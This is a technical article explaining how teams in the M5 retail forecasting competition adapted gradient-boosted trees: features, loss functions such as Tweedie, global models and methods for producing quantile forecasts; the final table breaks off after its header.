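The gradient-boosting algorithm has no component specific to time series, so teams adapted it to forecasting by choosing the input table, the loss function and how many series to train on at once.

### Two trees by hand

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same prediction to every case that ends up in the same group, called a leaf. Boosting starts with a crude prediction, such as the average, and then adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. Jerome Friedman proposed the method around 2000, and *Forecasting Framework for Open Access Time Series in Energy* (2016) notes that it had succeeded in several competitions well before M5. *Boosted Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) writes one step as:

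> Fₘ = Fₘ₋₁ + ρₘ × ψₘ

Here Fₘ₋₁ is the model so far, ψₘ is the new tree and ρₘ is the size of the step.

Suppose a product has four days of sales, and each tree can ask only one question. The starting prediction is the average, 4 units.

| Day | Price | Sales | First error | Forecast after tree 1 | Error | Forecast after tree 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | $3 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −2 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
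| Weekday | $2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| Weekend | $3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4.25 | −0.25 |
| Weekend | $2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5.75 | 2.25 |

The software tries every possible question. "Is it a weekend?" splits the first errors into groups that average −2 and +2, while "Is the price below $2.50?" gives groups that average −1.5 and +1.5. The weekend question removes more squared error, so the first tree uses it. With a step size of 0.5, the forecasts move by half of each group's average error, to 3 and 5. The price question removes more of the remaining squared error, so the second tree uses that. The total squared error falls from 26 to 14 after the first tree and to 7.25 after the second.

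More one-question trees would bring the forecasts close to 0.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 7.5, but no closer than that to the actual sales. The lower price adds two units on weekdays and four at weekends, and these trees can only add the same amount for it on both. A tree with a question about the weekend followed by one about the price can fit the difference.

The trees in M5 were much larger than this. One of Nasios and Vogklis's LightGBM models had 1,300 trees with up to 2,047 leaves each and a step size of 0.03. Each tree used a random half of the rows and a random half of the inputs. Small steps and random subsets make the model less likely to fit noise. LightGBM saves time by grouping the values of each input into bins, at most 100 in this model, and testing only the boundaries between bins.

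Each tree fits the plain errors when the loss is squared error, as in the example, and the gradient of the loss otherwise. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would fall if the forecast changed. A team could therefore switch to a different loss without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### From sales histories to a table

The competition's sales file had one row for each product in each store and one column for each of the 1,941 days. Boosted trees need one row per training example, so teams turned each daily figure into its own row. This gave about 59 million rows, or about 47 million without the weeks when a store did not sell the product.

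The M5 tutorial for Temporian, an open-source library for preparing time-series data, shows the conversion. The table below contains three days of the tutorial's data for one popular food product in a Wisconsin store, rearranged. The last column is the target, and the others are inputs, usually called features.

| Date | Weekday | SNAP day | Sales the day before | Sales 7 days before | Mean of previous 7 days | Mean of previous 28 days | Sales |
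|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2011 | Monday | No | 48 | 36 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 30 |
| 1 March 2011 | Tuesday | No | 30 | 29 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 42 |
| 2 March 2011 | Wednesday | Yes | 42 | 44 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 39 |

The order of the rows no longer matters, because each row contains its own summary of the past. The model can use only the information in the features, so the tutorial also adds the standard deviation of recent sales, the department's total over the last 28 days, and the events and SNAP days due five days later, since shoppers may buy early for a holiday.

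Nasios and Vogklis built about 80 features. Some identified the product, its department and the store. Trees work poorly when they treat a code with thousands of values as an ordinary number, so the team could replace each code with the average sales of the group it identified. They summarized each product's prices in each store by the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and number of different prices. They also added calendar events and SNAP days. They described past sales with lags (the sales a fixed number of days earlier) and with rolling means and standard deviations.

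Averages like these can leak information. If a product's average includes the days a team holds back to test its model, the model trains on information about the sales it will be tested on, and its test score looks better than it should. Januschowski and colleagues describe the leading teams' features as mostly standard and report that most successful teams used no outside data.

Boosted trees can forecast sales without using past sales as inputs. According to Makridakis and colleagues, Matthias Anderer, the runner-up in the accuracy track, trained LightGBM on calendar and price features alone, then adjusted the results with a neural network that used only past sales. Among the top 50 entries, his was one of the best for large totals but nearly the worst for individual products, where recent sales are probably more informative than the calendar.

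### Forecasting four weeks ahead

The previous day's sales are a useful feature, but a team that forecasts 28 days at once knows them only for the first day. This problem has two basic solutions.

A recursive forecast predicts the first day's sales, enters that prediction in the table as if it were real sales, uses it to predict the second day's, and so on. This makes full use of the latest data, but errors carry over to later days. If the model gives the previous day's sales a weight of 0.8, a first forecast that is 10 units too high makes the second 8 units too high and the third 6.4.

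Recursion causes a further problem for slow sellers. Their actual daily sales look like 0, 0, 1, 0, while a forecast of average sales might be 0.3 every day. After a week of recursion, the features for recent sales contain sequences that never occurred in training. Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong, who came third in the accuracy track with neural networks, trained on sampled predictions instead of actual past sales, which makes the training inputs more like those used in forecasting.

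The alternative is to use only lags of 28 days or more. Every feature is then known for the whole period and no error carries over, but the forecast for the first day ignores the last 27 days of sales. If a product suddenly became popular two weeks ago, that forecast won't reflect it. Masanori Miyahara, fourth in the accuracy track, trained a separate model for each of the four weeks as a compromise. The model for the first week can use sales from seven days earlier, and only the model for the last week is limited to lags of 28 days or more.

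The winner of the accuracy track, YeonJun Im, used both recursive and non-recursive models. In his validation tests, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so he averaged the forecasts of the two kinds. He trained one model of each kind for every store, every category in a store and every department in a store. That made 220 models, six of which contributed to each forecast.

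Nasios and Vogklis also found that forecasting recursively worked better than predicting all 28 days at once. The individual lags they list start 29 days back and would not need recursion, so any benefit presumably came from rolling averages that ended more recently.

Across the top 50 entries in the accuracy track, errors for individual products grew over the four-week forecast period, while errors for the larger totals stayed roughly constant. This suggests very recent sales help most in forecasting individual products.

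### A loss for sales with many zeros

Squared error works badly on a table that mixes fast and slow sellers. A miss of 20 units on a product that sells 100 a day counts 100 times as much as a miss of 2 units on a product that sells one a day, although both may be ordinary random variation. Trees trained on squared error would therefore use most of their splits to fit a few popular foods.

Many teams instead used the Tweedie loss, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie. For one row with sales y and forecast m, Nasios and Vogklis give it as:

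> loss = −y × m^(1−p) ÷ (1 − p) + m^(2−p) ÷ (2 − p)

The derivative of the Tweedie loss with respect to the forecast m is (m − y) ÷ m^p, where y is actual sales and p is between 1 and 2. This averages zero when m equals mean sales, so the best forecast is the mean, as it is with squared error. But the Tweedie derivative divides the error by m^p, which is proportional to the distribution's variance, so errors count less on products whose sales normally vary a lot.

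LightGBM applies this loss to the logarithm of the forecast, so each new tree fits (y − m) ÷ m^(p−1). With p = 1.5, a sale of 3 units against a forecast of 1 gives 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and a sale of 120 against a forecast of 100 gives 20 ÷ 10 = 2. The two rows therefore have equal influence on the next tree, whereas with squared error the second would have ten times as much as the first.

Working with logarithms also prevents negative forecasts and makes the trees' effects multiply instead of add. A tree that adds 0.2 to the logarithm raises the forecast by 22%, whether the product sells one unit every other day or 50 a day. This suits a shared model, because a weekend or a price cut is more likely to change different products' sales by a similar percentage than by the same number of units.

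The distribution the loss is based on also fits sparse sales fairly well. It models the total of a random number of purchases, each of random size, so it can produce exact zeros and has a long right tail. For sales with a mean of one and a variance of three, the chance of zero is 51% with p = 1.5 and 69% with p = 1.1. The negative binomial distribution in the earlier example gave 58%, and the Poisson gives 37%.

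The choice of p therefore matters, and Nasios and Vogklis report it inconsistently. They write that they used the default of 1.5, but they list 1.1 in the settings for both LightGBM models. At 1.1, the loss is close to the Poisson loss, and the popular product in the example would have about six times as much influence on the fit as the slow seller.

Januschowski and colleagues report that contestants found the Tweedie loss particularly effective, but it wasn't essential. Of the top five teams in the accuracy track, three used it or a variant, one used a Poisson loss and one designed its own asymmetric loss. A model trained with the Tweedie loss also forecasts only the mean, so teams in the uncertainty track still needed a way to get the nine quantiles.

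### Why one model for many series helps

A single product's history contains little evidence about most things that affect its sales. The test period included Memorial Day, which occurs only five times in the training data. For a product that sells one unit on 30% of days, average sales over five days have a standard error of about 0.2 units, or two-thirds of its average daily sales. A model trained only on this product can't distinguish a real holiday effect from chance. If 500 such products respond in the same way and their sales are otherwise independent, the standard error of their average over those five days is only about 3% of average daily sales.

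A shared model can also learn the effect of price changes from other products. One food product in the Temporian tutorial cost $2 in each of its first 20 weeks in a California store, so its own sales over that time don't show what a price cut would do, but other foods' sales do. A shared model can also forecast a product that a store began to sell last month from the sales of similar products.

A model trained on pooled series can still give products different forecasts, because a tree can split the rows by store or department and then treat each group differently. The settings determine how finely a tree can divide the rows. Nasios and Vogklis required at least 4,095 rows in every leaf, but one product in one store has at most 1,941. Every leaf therefore had to combine at least three series, and no tree could make a rule for a single product in a single store.

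Most teams divided the series among several models instead of training one on all of them. Many trained one for each store or department, which still pools hundreds or thousands of series. The term "global model" covers these models as well as a single model trained on everything, and how much to pool was one of a team's main choices.

Makridakis and colleagues list this kind of cross-learning among the main reasons for the leading teams' success, and write that essentially all of the top 50 in the accuracy track used it. However, the organisers had descriptions of only 17 of those 50 methods. The leaders also differed from the benchmarks in using more inputs, different loss functions and averages of many models.

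The organisers ran two of their accuracy-track benchmarks both as one pooled model and as a separate model for each series, which allows a more direct comparison. Lower scores are better.

| Method | One model per series | One pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| Random forest | 1.010 | 1.065 |

Pooling improved the neural network by less than 2% and made the random forest, which averages many independent trees, about 5% worse. All four versions were far behind the track's best benchmark, exponential smoothing, which scored 0.671. But this was a poor test of what the leading teams did. The pooled versions trained on three random 14-day windows from each series, about 91,000 windows in all, and had no price or calendar data. The effects of prices and the calendar are the main things a pooled model could have learned from some products and applied to others.

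Calendar inputs can also help a great deal without pooling. The organisers added two to an exponential smoothing model of total sales: the number of states with a SNAP day, and whether there was a special event. This cut the error for total sales by 25.5% and improved the overall score by 5.7%. The overall gain was smaller because the method divided the forecast for the total among the products in fixed proportions, so the product forecasts barely changed. Pooling lets a model estimate such effects for thousands of products whose own histories are too short and noisy to estimate them from.

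### Can one model match thousands?

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that having to use the same function for every series restricts a global model less than it seems to. Forecasters had long assumed that, because of this restriction, a global model works only if the series are similar.

They argue that a single global function can produce any set of forecasts that local methods can, however dissimilar the series are. A local method forecasts each series from its own history alone. If all the histories differ, one function, in the extreme case a lookup table, can give each history the same forecast as the local method did. If two histories are identical, the local method must give them identical forecasts, so the function can do the same.

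This requires the global function to take the whole history as input. Suppose two products had the same daily sales last week but very different sales last year. Local models fitted to each product's full history could forecast them differently even if they used only the last seven days as input, but a global model with the same seven inputs would give both products the same forecast. It needs sales from further back or other features that distinguish the products, such as an identity code.

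A model that does not use a series' own past has no such guarantee. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of forecasting ice-cream and umbrella sales from temperature alone. The same temperature should lead to different forecasts for the two products, so one function can't forecast both unless it also receives past sales. Anderer's models without past sales avoided this problem only to the extent that their other inputs distinguished the products.

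The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it. A second result concerns how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. Let K be the number of series, N the number of effectively independent observations in each, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the global method chooses from J possible functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

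> error on new data < training error + √[(log J + log(2/δ)) ÷ (2NK)]

For local methods, log J becomes the sum of the logarithms for all K series. If each series has three candidate models, the whole set has 3^K combinations, and each extra series triples that number. The complexity of the global method stays constant as the data grow.

For example, with 100 effective observations in each of the 30,490 product-store series, 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 0.19 for local methods and 0.001 for a global one, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. The global method could choose from 1,000^30,490 functions before its bound became as loose as the local one. This is why Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend global models that are much more complex than any sensible model of a single series, and large boosted trees fit that advice.

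The bound assumes that the loss has a maximum and that the number of candidate functions is finite, both of which are easy to arrange in practice. It describes the worst case, so a better bound does not guarantee a better forecast. It also applies to the average over all series. For any one series, a local model with the same candidates has the better bound, because it only has to fit that series.

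The assumption that the series are independent fits M5 worst, because products in the same store share customers, weather and holidays. If the errors of every pair of series had a correlation of 0.05, the average error over all 30,490 series would vary about as much as the average over 20 independent ones. Montero-Manso and Hyndman accept that the guarantee for global models no longer holds when series depend heavily on each other, although forecasters can still try these models.

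Their experiments support the general argument. On 617 monthly series from the first M competition, one linear model with 25 coefficients beat standard methods fitted to each series. ARIMA needed about 1,600 coefficients for the same data. Local models usually fitted the training data more closely but lost more accuracy on new data, so their weakness was overfitting rather than an inability to describe the patterns. When the researchers split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each group, accuracy improved. The series within each group were no more alike than those in the full set, so the gain came from a more complex model rather than from pooling similar series.

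The evidence for trees in the same paper is weaker. On the monthly data from the third M competition, boosted trees with nearly default settings were less accurate than the global linear model, which was itself much less accurate than the local methods. The researchers note that tuning might have helped. But the trees had only past values as inputs, and their poor result suggests that the features the M5 teams added accounted for much of the accuracy of trees in that competition.

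Longer memory also failed to help on two data sets with many zeros: monthly sales of car parts and weekly profits on a retailer's products. Global models with very few lags beat the local methods by a wide margin, but adding lags made them worse. Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for this. Each lag of a slow seller may be mostly noise. If so, rolling means like those in M5 are a better way to use a long history, because they condense many days into one number.

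The theory explains why a single model can work for thousands of different products, but it does not favour trees over other global models or rule out good local ones. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a local model is often the only practical way to express what forecasters already know about how a series behaves. The sixth-placed team in the uncertainty track did this when it chose a distribution for counts.

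### Why teams chose trees over neural networks

A neural network can also be a global model and learn from the same table. Januschowski and colleagues attribute the preference for trees mainly to how easy they are to use.

Trees do not need scaled features. Each split only compares a value with a threshold, so multiplying a whole column by 1,000 does not change how the tree divides the rows. Neural networks are often highly sensitive to scale, and past sales are especially difficult for them because one product may sell a hundred times as much as another. Scaling does affect trees if a team divides each product's sales by that product's own average, because this changes how the rows rank.

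LightGBM and XGBoost, another widely used boosting program, also accept missing values and category codes directly, which users of other software may have to fill in or convert themselves. With the default settings, a first attempt is often competitive. One team came 59th out of 5,507 in the accuracy track with LightGBM and very little work on features.

Boosted trees train quickly, so a team can test many ideas in the three or four months of a competition. Contestants can also share their work easily. Someone who reads about a useful feature on the Kaggle forum can add it as one more column, whereas it is often hard to move part of one neural network into another. The leading teams did not need to change the boosting algorithm, and they left it as it was.

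Neural networks were a riskier choice than boosted trees. Januschowski and colleagues ran two from the same software package with default settings. DeepAR did badly until they changed its output distribution, but MQCNN had a mean loss of 0.351 on product-store sales. The winner of the uncertainty track had 0.336 on the same measure, and only one of the next four teams did better than 0.351. An off-the-shelf network could therefore have been competitive at that level, but a contestant would not have known in advance which one to pick. The comparison also leaves out the levels that carry more than 90% of the competition's weight.

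Some of the trees' advantage came from the software available in 2020. LightGBM included the Tweedie loss, but none of the neural forecasting packages did. Jeon and Seong wrote their own Tweedie loss for DeepAR and came third in the accuracy track. A practical drawback of trees is that they may need all the data in memory at once, while networks can read it in pieces.

The number of LightGBM entries near the top is weak evidence that LightGBM was the most accurate method. Much of the public discussion and code for the accuracy track was about LightGBM, so it would probably have filled many of the top places even if it were no better than the alternatives. Nobody has published a count of the methods used by all teams, so we can't compare the methods' success rates.

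Januschowski and colleagues argue that neural networks can be very competitive when experts build them. The second- and third-placed entries in the accuracy track used them, and after intense research Amazon replaced trees with neural networks to forecast products with little sales history. Two of the researchers helped develop DeepAR, a neural network, so they are not neutral, but this also makes their praise of trees more credible.

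Januschowski and colleagues also disagree with the organisers, Makridakis and Spiliotis, who think expert forecasters will become less necessary. The organisers had some grounds for this, because Im was an undergraduate with little forecasting experience. Januschowski and colleagues reply that large gains in accuracy usually come from changes to the core model, which contestants had little time to attempt. They think experts are still needed to make trees produce probabilistic forecasts, to model sales with many zeros and to make better use of the hierarchy of products and stores. M5 can't settle this, since it tested what people could do with existing tools in a few months, but it showed that applying those tools well took less specialist knowledge than many forecasters had assumed.

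### Trees do not extrapolate

A tree gives the same prediction to everything in a leaf, so its forecast doesn't change beyond the highest and lowest thresholds. In the four-day example, the lowest price was $2. If the shop cut the price to $1, the model would make the same forecast as for $2, because both are below $2.50. More trees would not help, since none could have a threshold below the lowest price in the data.

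Boosted trees also have trouble with growth over time. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) plots Walmart's total sales over the 1,941 days and finds a clear upward trend. It warns that tree models may be unsuitable for forecasting this total because they can't continue a trend past the range of the training data.

Pooling greatly reduces the problem for individual products. If a product's sales double from two units a day to four, that level is new for the product, but the training data includes thousands of others that sell four a day. Pooling doesn't help with the total for all ten stores, because when that total reaches a record, no other series in the data has ever been that high.

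Anderer dealt with this in the accuracy track by scaling his LightGBM forecasts so that their totals followed the trend in his neural network's forecasts. Another option is to remove the trend, train the trees on what remains and then add the trend back. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) objects that fitting a separate trend to each series is hard to maintain for thousands of series and gives up the benefit of learning across them. It instead adapts the trees so that they can forecast beyond the training range. It also describes earlier work that replaced the constant in each leaf with a regression fitted to many series.

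A flat forecast was a small disadvantage over the four weeks of M5. If total sales grow by 10% a year, a forecast that starts at the right level and stays flat is about 0.7% too low after 28 days and about 9% too low after a year.

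## How teams turned point forecasts into distributions

Boosted trees trained with a squared-error or Tweedie loss predict average sales, and the average alone doesn't determine the quantiles. A product that sells one unit every day and a product that sells ten units on one day in ten have the same average, but their 0.975 quantiles are 1 and 10.

The winners of the uncertainty track trained trees directly on pinball loss. The runners-up took quantiles from histograms of past sales, and the third-placed team multiplied its point forecasts by fixed factors. Other teams built distributions from the errors of earlier forecasts. After the contest, researchers at Amazon tested a method that groups past cases by their forecast. Some teams instead assumed a probability distribution for counts. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* combines an assumed distribution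 with LightGBM. The method forecasts each product's total sales, divides the total among the stores in proportion, and then applies the distribution.

These methods differ mainly in what can affect the width of the forecast distribution. In some, the width can depend on any input, such as an upcoming holiday, while in others it depends only on the size of the point forecast.

### Training a separate model for each quantile

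Boosted trees can forecast a quantile if they are trained with pinball loss instead of the usual loss function. *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) explains that each model trained this way forecasts one quantile, so a team trains several, each with a different quantile level u.

Each new tree fits the gradient of the loss, which depends on whether sales were above or below the forecast but not on the size of the miss. For quantile u, a training row pulls the forecast up with strength u if sales were above it, and down with strength 1 − u if they were below. Suppose 1,000 rows have the same forecast for the 0.975 quantile, and sales were above it in 25 of them. The upward pull is 25 × 0.975 = 24.375 and the downward pull is 975 × 0.025 = 24.375, so the forecast does not change. If sales were above it in 60 rows, the upward pull would be larger and the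 next trees would raise the forecast.

The main advantage is that the trees can learn when sales are hard to predict. If sales vary more than usual before a holiday, the model for the 0.975 quantile can raise its forecast for those days while the median forecast stays the same.

The main difficulty is that the tails contain little data. Total sales have only 1,941 days of history, so a correct 0.995 quantile would have about ten days above it. The model must learn from those ten days how the upper limit varies with the weekday, the season and holidays. But the product-store level has about 47 million rows, so about 235,000 should lie above the quantile.

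Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*, describe the techniques behind the winning entry and warn that boosted trees easily overfit time series. *Uncertainty 上位の解法*, a set of Japanese notes on the leading teams' write-ups, lists the LightGBM settings that the winners tried for their quantile models, which ranged from 200 to 400 trees with 20 to 90 leaves each. The largest could have 36,000 leaves, compared with up to 2.7 million in the large LightGBM model that Nasios and Vogklis trained on all stores.

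The winners searched for model settings separately at each aggregation level. At the three product levels, ten or fewer random combinations were enough. At the other levels they tried up to 50, and the best model was a few percent better than the next best. The amount of data may explain the difference, since settings should matter more with a few thousand rows than with millions. One model for each quantile at each level would take 108 models, or more if the team kept several versions of each.

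According to the same notes, the winners tested features by adding them one at a time to a squared-error model of product-store sales. One feature was a product's sales divided by the average for its store. The winners did not use prices, outside data or product codes, so the trees could tell products apart only by their sales history and other shared features. Lokad also reports that the winners used no prices or outside data.

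They also tried neural networks, which were about as accurate as LightGBM at the product levels but less accurate at the others. The amount of data may again explain the difference.

The winners trained many models but kept each run to between five and ten minutes by using only part of the data. Lokad says they reported "a couple hours" on one workstation for the whole forecast. It guesses that Walmart manages more than 100 million combinations of product and store, over 3,000 times as many as in M5, and that each forecast at that scale would take tens of thousands of computing hours with the winners' method. Lokad sells a rival approach, and its estimate assumes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of series. A retailer could train on a sample, as the winners did, but would still have to forecast every product.

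### When quantiles cross

Models trained separately for each quantile can contradict each other, a problem forecasters call quantile crossing. For example, the model for the 0.75 quantile might forecast 5 units for Saturday while the model for the 0.835 quantile forecasts 4. The forecasts would then put the chance of selling 4 or fewer at 83.5% and the chance of selling 5 or fewer at 75%, which is impossible.

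Quantile forecasts can cross because the model for each quantile makes its own splits and has its own random errors. For example, one model may have a rule for Saturdays that another lacks. Neighbouring quantiles are the most likely to cross, especially for slow sellers, whose lower quantiles are often all zero. When the correct forecasts are equal, even a tiny error can put them in the wrong order.

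The simplest remedy is to sort the nine forecasts from lowest to highest. This always lowers the total pinball loss, and the saving doesn't depend on how much the shop sells. If the forecast for a lower probability u is a, and the forecast for a higher probability v is b, with a larger than b, then swapping them saves:

> saving = (v − u) × (a − b)

In the example, the swap lowers the sum of the two losses by 0.085 × 1 = 0.085. The sum falls from 0.665 to 0.58 if the shop sells 3 units, and from 2.42 to 2.335 if it sells 6. The M5 score gives all nine quantiles of a series the same weight and scale, so a team could sort its forecasts without worsening its score.

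Sorting makes the forecasts consistent but not necessarily accurate. If the correct 0.75 and 0.835 quantiles for Saturday are 7 and 8, the sorted forecasts of 4 and 5 are still much too low.

### Multiplying a point forecast by fixed factors

Nasios and Vogklis, who placed third, started with their point forecasts for the accuracy track. They summed the product-store forecasts to get forecasts for every series at the other levels, and treated all the forecasts as medians. They then multiplied each median by eight factors, one for each of the other quantiles. All series at the same level had the same factors, and the table shows some of them.

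| Level | One series contains | 0.005 | 0.165 | 0.835 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All sales | 0.890 | 0.963 | 1.037 | 1.143 |
| 3 | Store | 0.848 | 0.950 | 1.049 | 1.186 |
| 9 | Department in a store | 0.707 | 0.905 | 1.095 | 1.335 |
| 10 | Product | 0.249 | 0.707 | 1.323 | 2.041 |
| 11 | Product in a state | 0.111 | 0.590 | 1.504 | 2.662 |
| 12 | Product in a store | 0.005 | 0.295 | 2.328 | 4.066 |

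If the forecast for all ten stores is 40,000 units, the 0.995 quantile is 40,000 × 1.143 = 45,720 and the 0.005 quantile is 35,600. If the forecast for one product in one store is 2 units, the same two quantiles are about 8.1 and 0.01.

As a percentage of sales, the range is narrower for the total than for a single product because random variation in individual products' sales partly cancels out. If the variance is three times the mean, a product that sells an average of 2 units a day has a standard deviation of 2.4 units, or 122% of its average sales. For a total of 40,000 units from independent products, the standard deviation would be 346 units, or 0.9%.

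But most of the factors for the total fit a standard deviation of about 4%, so independent variation between products would explain only a small part of the uncertainty in the total. The rest comes from things that affect many products at once, such as the weather, and from errors in forecasting the overall level of sales.

The factors are nearly symmetrical at levels 1 to 9, where the team used normal distributions, according to the Japanese notes. It used skewed distributions for the product levels. Sales of a single product can't fall below zero but can easily be several times their average, so a symmetrical range would not fit. The team also raised the 0.995 factor by 2% or 3% at every level. For the total, reflecting 0.890 around 1 gives 1.110, and multiplying that by 1.03 gives 1.143.

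Nasios and Vogklis chose the factors that minimized WSPL over one 28-day period, the last before the test. They had three validation periods for their point forecasts but ran out of time to use the others. Four weeks are far too short to measure the extreme quantiles of total sales directly, so their forecasts of those quantiles depended mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

This validation period covers days 1,914 to 1,941, but the paper lists days 1 to 1,940 as its training data. If this isn't a misprint, the team trained on almost all the sales it used to test its forecasts, which would make the errors and the factors too small. The two LightGBM entries in the team's blend do have unusually low errors for this period, about 0.47 on the accuracy track's measure compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other two periods. The neural networks' errors show no similar drop, and the full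 blend's error was ordinary, so any effect on the factors was probably small.

A more serious weakness is that fast and slow sellers at the same level share factors. If sales follow a negative binomial distribution with a variance three times the mean, the correct 0.975 quantile is 6 for a product that averages one sale a day and about 76 for one that averages 50. The level-12 factor for this quantile, 3.548, gives 3.5 and 177 instead. No single factor could suit both products, because relative variation falls as average sales rise.

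### Replacing most of the model with recent sales

Nasios and Vogklis corrected their product-store forecasts with quantiles from each product's own recent sales in that store. The final formula for the eight quantiles other than the median was:

> forecast = 0.2 × F + 0.7 × (Q₃₆₄ + 1.75 × Q₂₈) ÷ 2.75 + 0.1 × (W₃₆₄ + W₈₄) ÷ 2

F is the point forecast multiplied by its factor. Q₃₆₄ and Q₂₈ are the quantiles of daily sales over the last 364 and 28 days. W₃₆₄ and W₈₄ are what the team calls weekly sales quantiles, over the last 364 and 84 days.

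The model-based estimate had a weight of 20%, and past sales had the other 80%, including 45% for the last 28 days. At level 11, a product's sales in one state, the team gave past sales only 9%, and it made no correction at the other levels.

Suppose the point forecast is 1 unit, so F for the 0.975 quantile is 3.5. If that quantile was 6 over the last 364 days and 5 over the last 28, and the two weekly figures are 6 and 5, the final forecast is:

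> 0.2 × 3.548 + 0.7 × 5.364 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 5.0

This corrects much of the problem with shared factors, because the past sales are the product's own. But it also gives the model little influence on the upper quantiles. If the model's forecast doubles to 2 units because of a holiday, the 0.975 quantile rises only from 5.0 to 5.7.

Nasios and Vogklis report that combining several models improved their rank by almost 90 places, and that the corrections at levels 11 and 12 then moved them into the prizes. In the level-12 comparison by Januschowski and colleagues, they were close behind the winners at three of the four upper quantiles. Their weighted quantile loss was 0.695 against the winners' 0.687 at the 0.75 quantile, 0.591 against 0.585 at 0.835, and 0.193 against 0.182 at 0.975.

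They did much worse at the median, where the correction did not apply. Their models forecast average sales, which are often far from the median for slow sellers. For the product that sells one unit on 30% of days, a median forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss 40% higher than the correct forecast of zero. The median and the four lower quantiles account for nearly three-quarters of the gap between the team and the winners at this level.

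The published formula can also make quantiles cross, even though the team did not train a separate model for each one. Suppose a product sells one unit on 20% of days. Its point forecast of 0.2 becomes the median forecast. Its actual 0.75 quantile over any long enough period is zero. If all four historical figures are also zero, the formula gives a 0.75 quantile forecast of 0.2 × 1.884 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is below the median forecast. Sorting the two forecasts would help a little, but setting both to zero would be better.

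At the higher levels, the score depended heavily on the point forecasts. According to the Japanese notes, the team's scores in the two tracks were closely correlated when it submitted further forecasts after the deadline. This is expected because, if the factors stay the same, a point forecast that is 5% too low makes all nine quantiles 5% too low.

### How the runner-up used histograms

The second-placed team, GoodsForecast, combined three methods. Mamonov, Golubyatnikov and colleagues (2022), in *GoodsForecast second-place solution in M5 Uncertainty track*, describe them as follows:

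- A histogram of past sales estimated the distribution.
- Singular spectrum analysis estimated trends. This technique cuts a series into overlapping stretches and finds a few patterns, such as a slow rise or a weekly cycle, that together reproduce most of it.
- A machine-learning model captured the effects of external factors.

Chiew and Choong say that the team used LightGBM, the machine-learning model, for the point forecasts and took the quantiles from the histograms. The team used its judgement to decide how to combine the methods at each aggregation level, to suit the M5 data. Someone would have to make these choices again for another retailer, so the entry is harder to apply elsewhere than a method that sets its weights by a fixed rule.

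Finally, the team rounded its quantiles to the nearest whole number, which improved its score because sales are whole numbers. Expected pinball loss changes in a straight line between neighbouring whole numbers, so for any forecast between 3 and 4 units, either 3 or 4 must do at least as well. Rounding sometimes picks the wrong one, but it avoids common errors such as forecasting a median of 0.3 for a product that sells nothing on most days. This may partly explain why GoodsForecast had the lowest loss of the top five teams at the product-store median.

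Some of the lowest product-store quantiles were still too high after rounding. The cause must be the team's histograms or the way it combined the methods.

A histogram of a product's whole sales history is a weak forecast by itself, as Kolassa's benchmarks at level 12 showed. Nasios and Vogklis gave extra weight to the last four weeks, which helps when sales have recently risen or fallen. It also makes the estimates noisier, since the 0.995 quantile over 28 days is roughly the highest daily sales figure.

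### Using the errors of earlier forecasts

A forecaster can build a range around any point forecast from past errors. The forecaster holds back some data, forecasts it and records how far each forecast was from actual sales. If 95% of the forecasts missed by 3 units or less, the 95% interval for a new forecast of 10 units runs from 7 to 13. Januschowski and colleagues identify this technique as conformal prediction, a general method for turning point forecasts into intervals.

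The errors must come from data that the model did not train on, because a large boosted-tree model can fit its training data much more closely than new data. They should also come from forecasts made as far ahead as the forecast they will be applied to. A retailer that measures its errors one day ahead and uses them for a forecast four weeks ahead will usually make the intervals too narrow.

Hasson, Wang and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that, in the basic version, every interval has the same width and is symmetrical around the forecast. This works badly across products with very different sales. With a margin of 3 units, the interval for a product with a forecast of 0.5 runs from −2.5 to 3.5, and the interval for a product with a forecast of 50 runs from 47 to 53. The first is likely to contain almost every outcome and the second only a small share. The intervals can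 still contain 95% of outcomes across all products even when most of them are too wide or too narrow.

One remedy is to calculate errors separately for each level or group of similar products. Another is to divide sales by the forecast and take the quantiles of that ratio, which gives factors much like those of Nasios and Vogklis. Using quantiles of the signed errors rather than absolute errors also allows the range to extend further above the forecast than below it. More elaborate versions of conformal prediction let the width of the range vary from case to case, but Hasson and colleagues note that one such version needs two quantile models as inputs. A team that has trained those models has already solved much of the problem.

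### Grouping past cases by their forecast

Hasson and colleagues propose another way to turn point forecasts into quantiles, called the Level Set Forecaster. It assumes that cases with similar point forecasts have similar sales distributions.

An ordinary tree forecasts the average sales of the training rows in a leaf. A quantile regression forest, a variant of the random forest, keeps the individual sales figures so that it can estimate quantiles from them. Amazon used a version of this method for products with little or no sales history. The method doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees, because no single leaf groups all the rows with the same final forecast.

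The Level Set Forecaster creates such groups after training:

1. Train any point-forecasting model and use it to forecast every row of the training data.
2. Sort the rows by forecast and put rows with the same forecast together.
3. Starting from the lowest forecast, merge neighbouring groups until each has at least a chosen number of rows. If the last group is too small, merge it with the one before it.
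4. For a new case, calculate the point forecast, find the training row with the nearest forecast, and take the quantiles of actual sales in that row's group.

Here is a small example with ten training rows and a minimum group size of five.

| Group | Forecasts in the training data | Actual sales | Median | 0.75 quantile | 0.835 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
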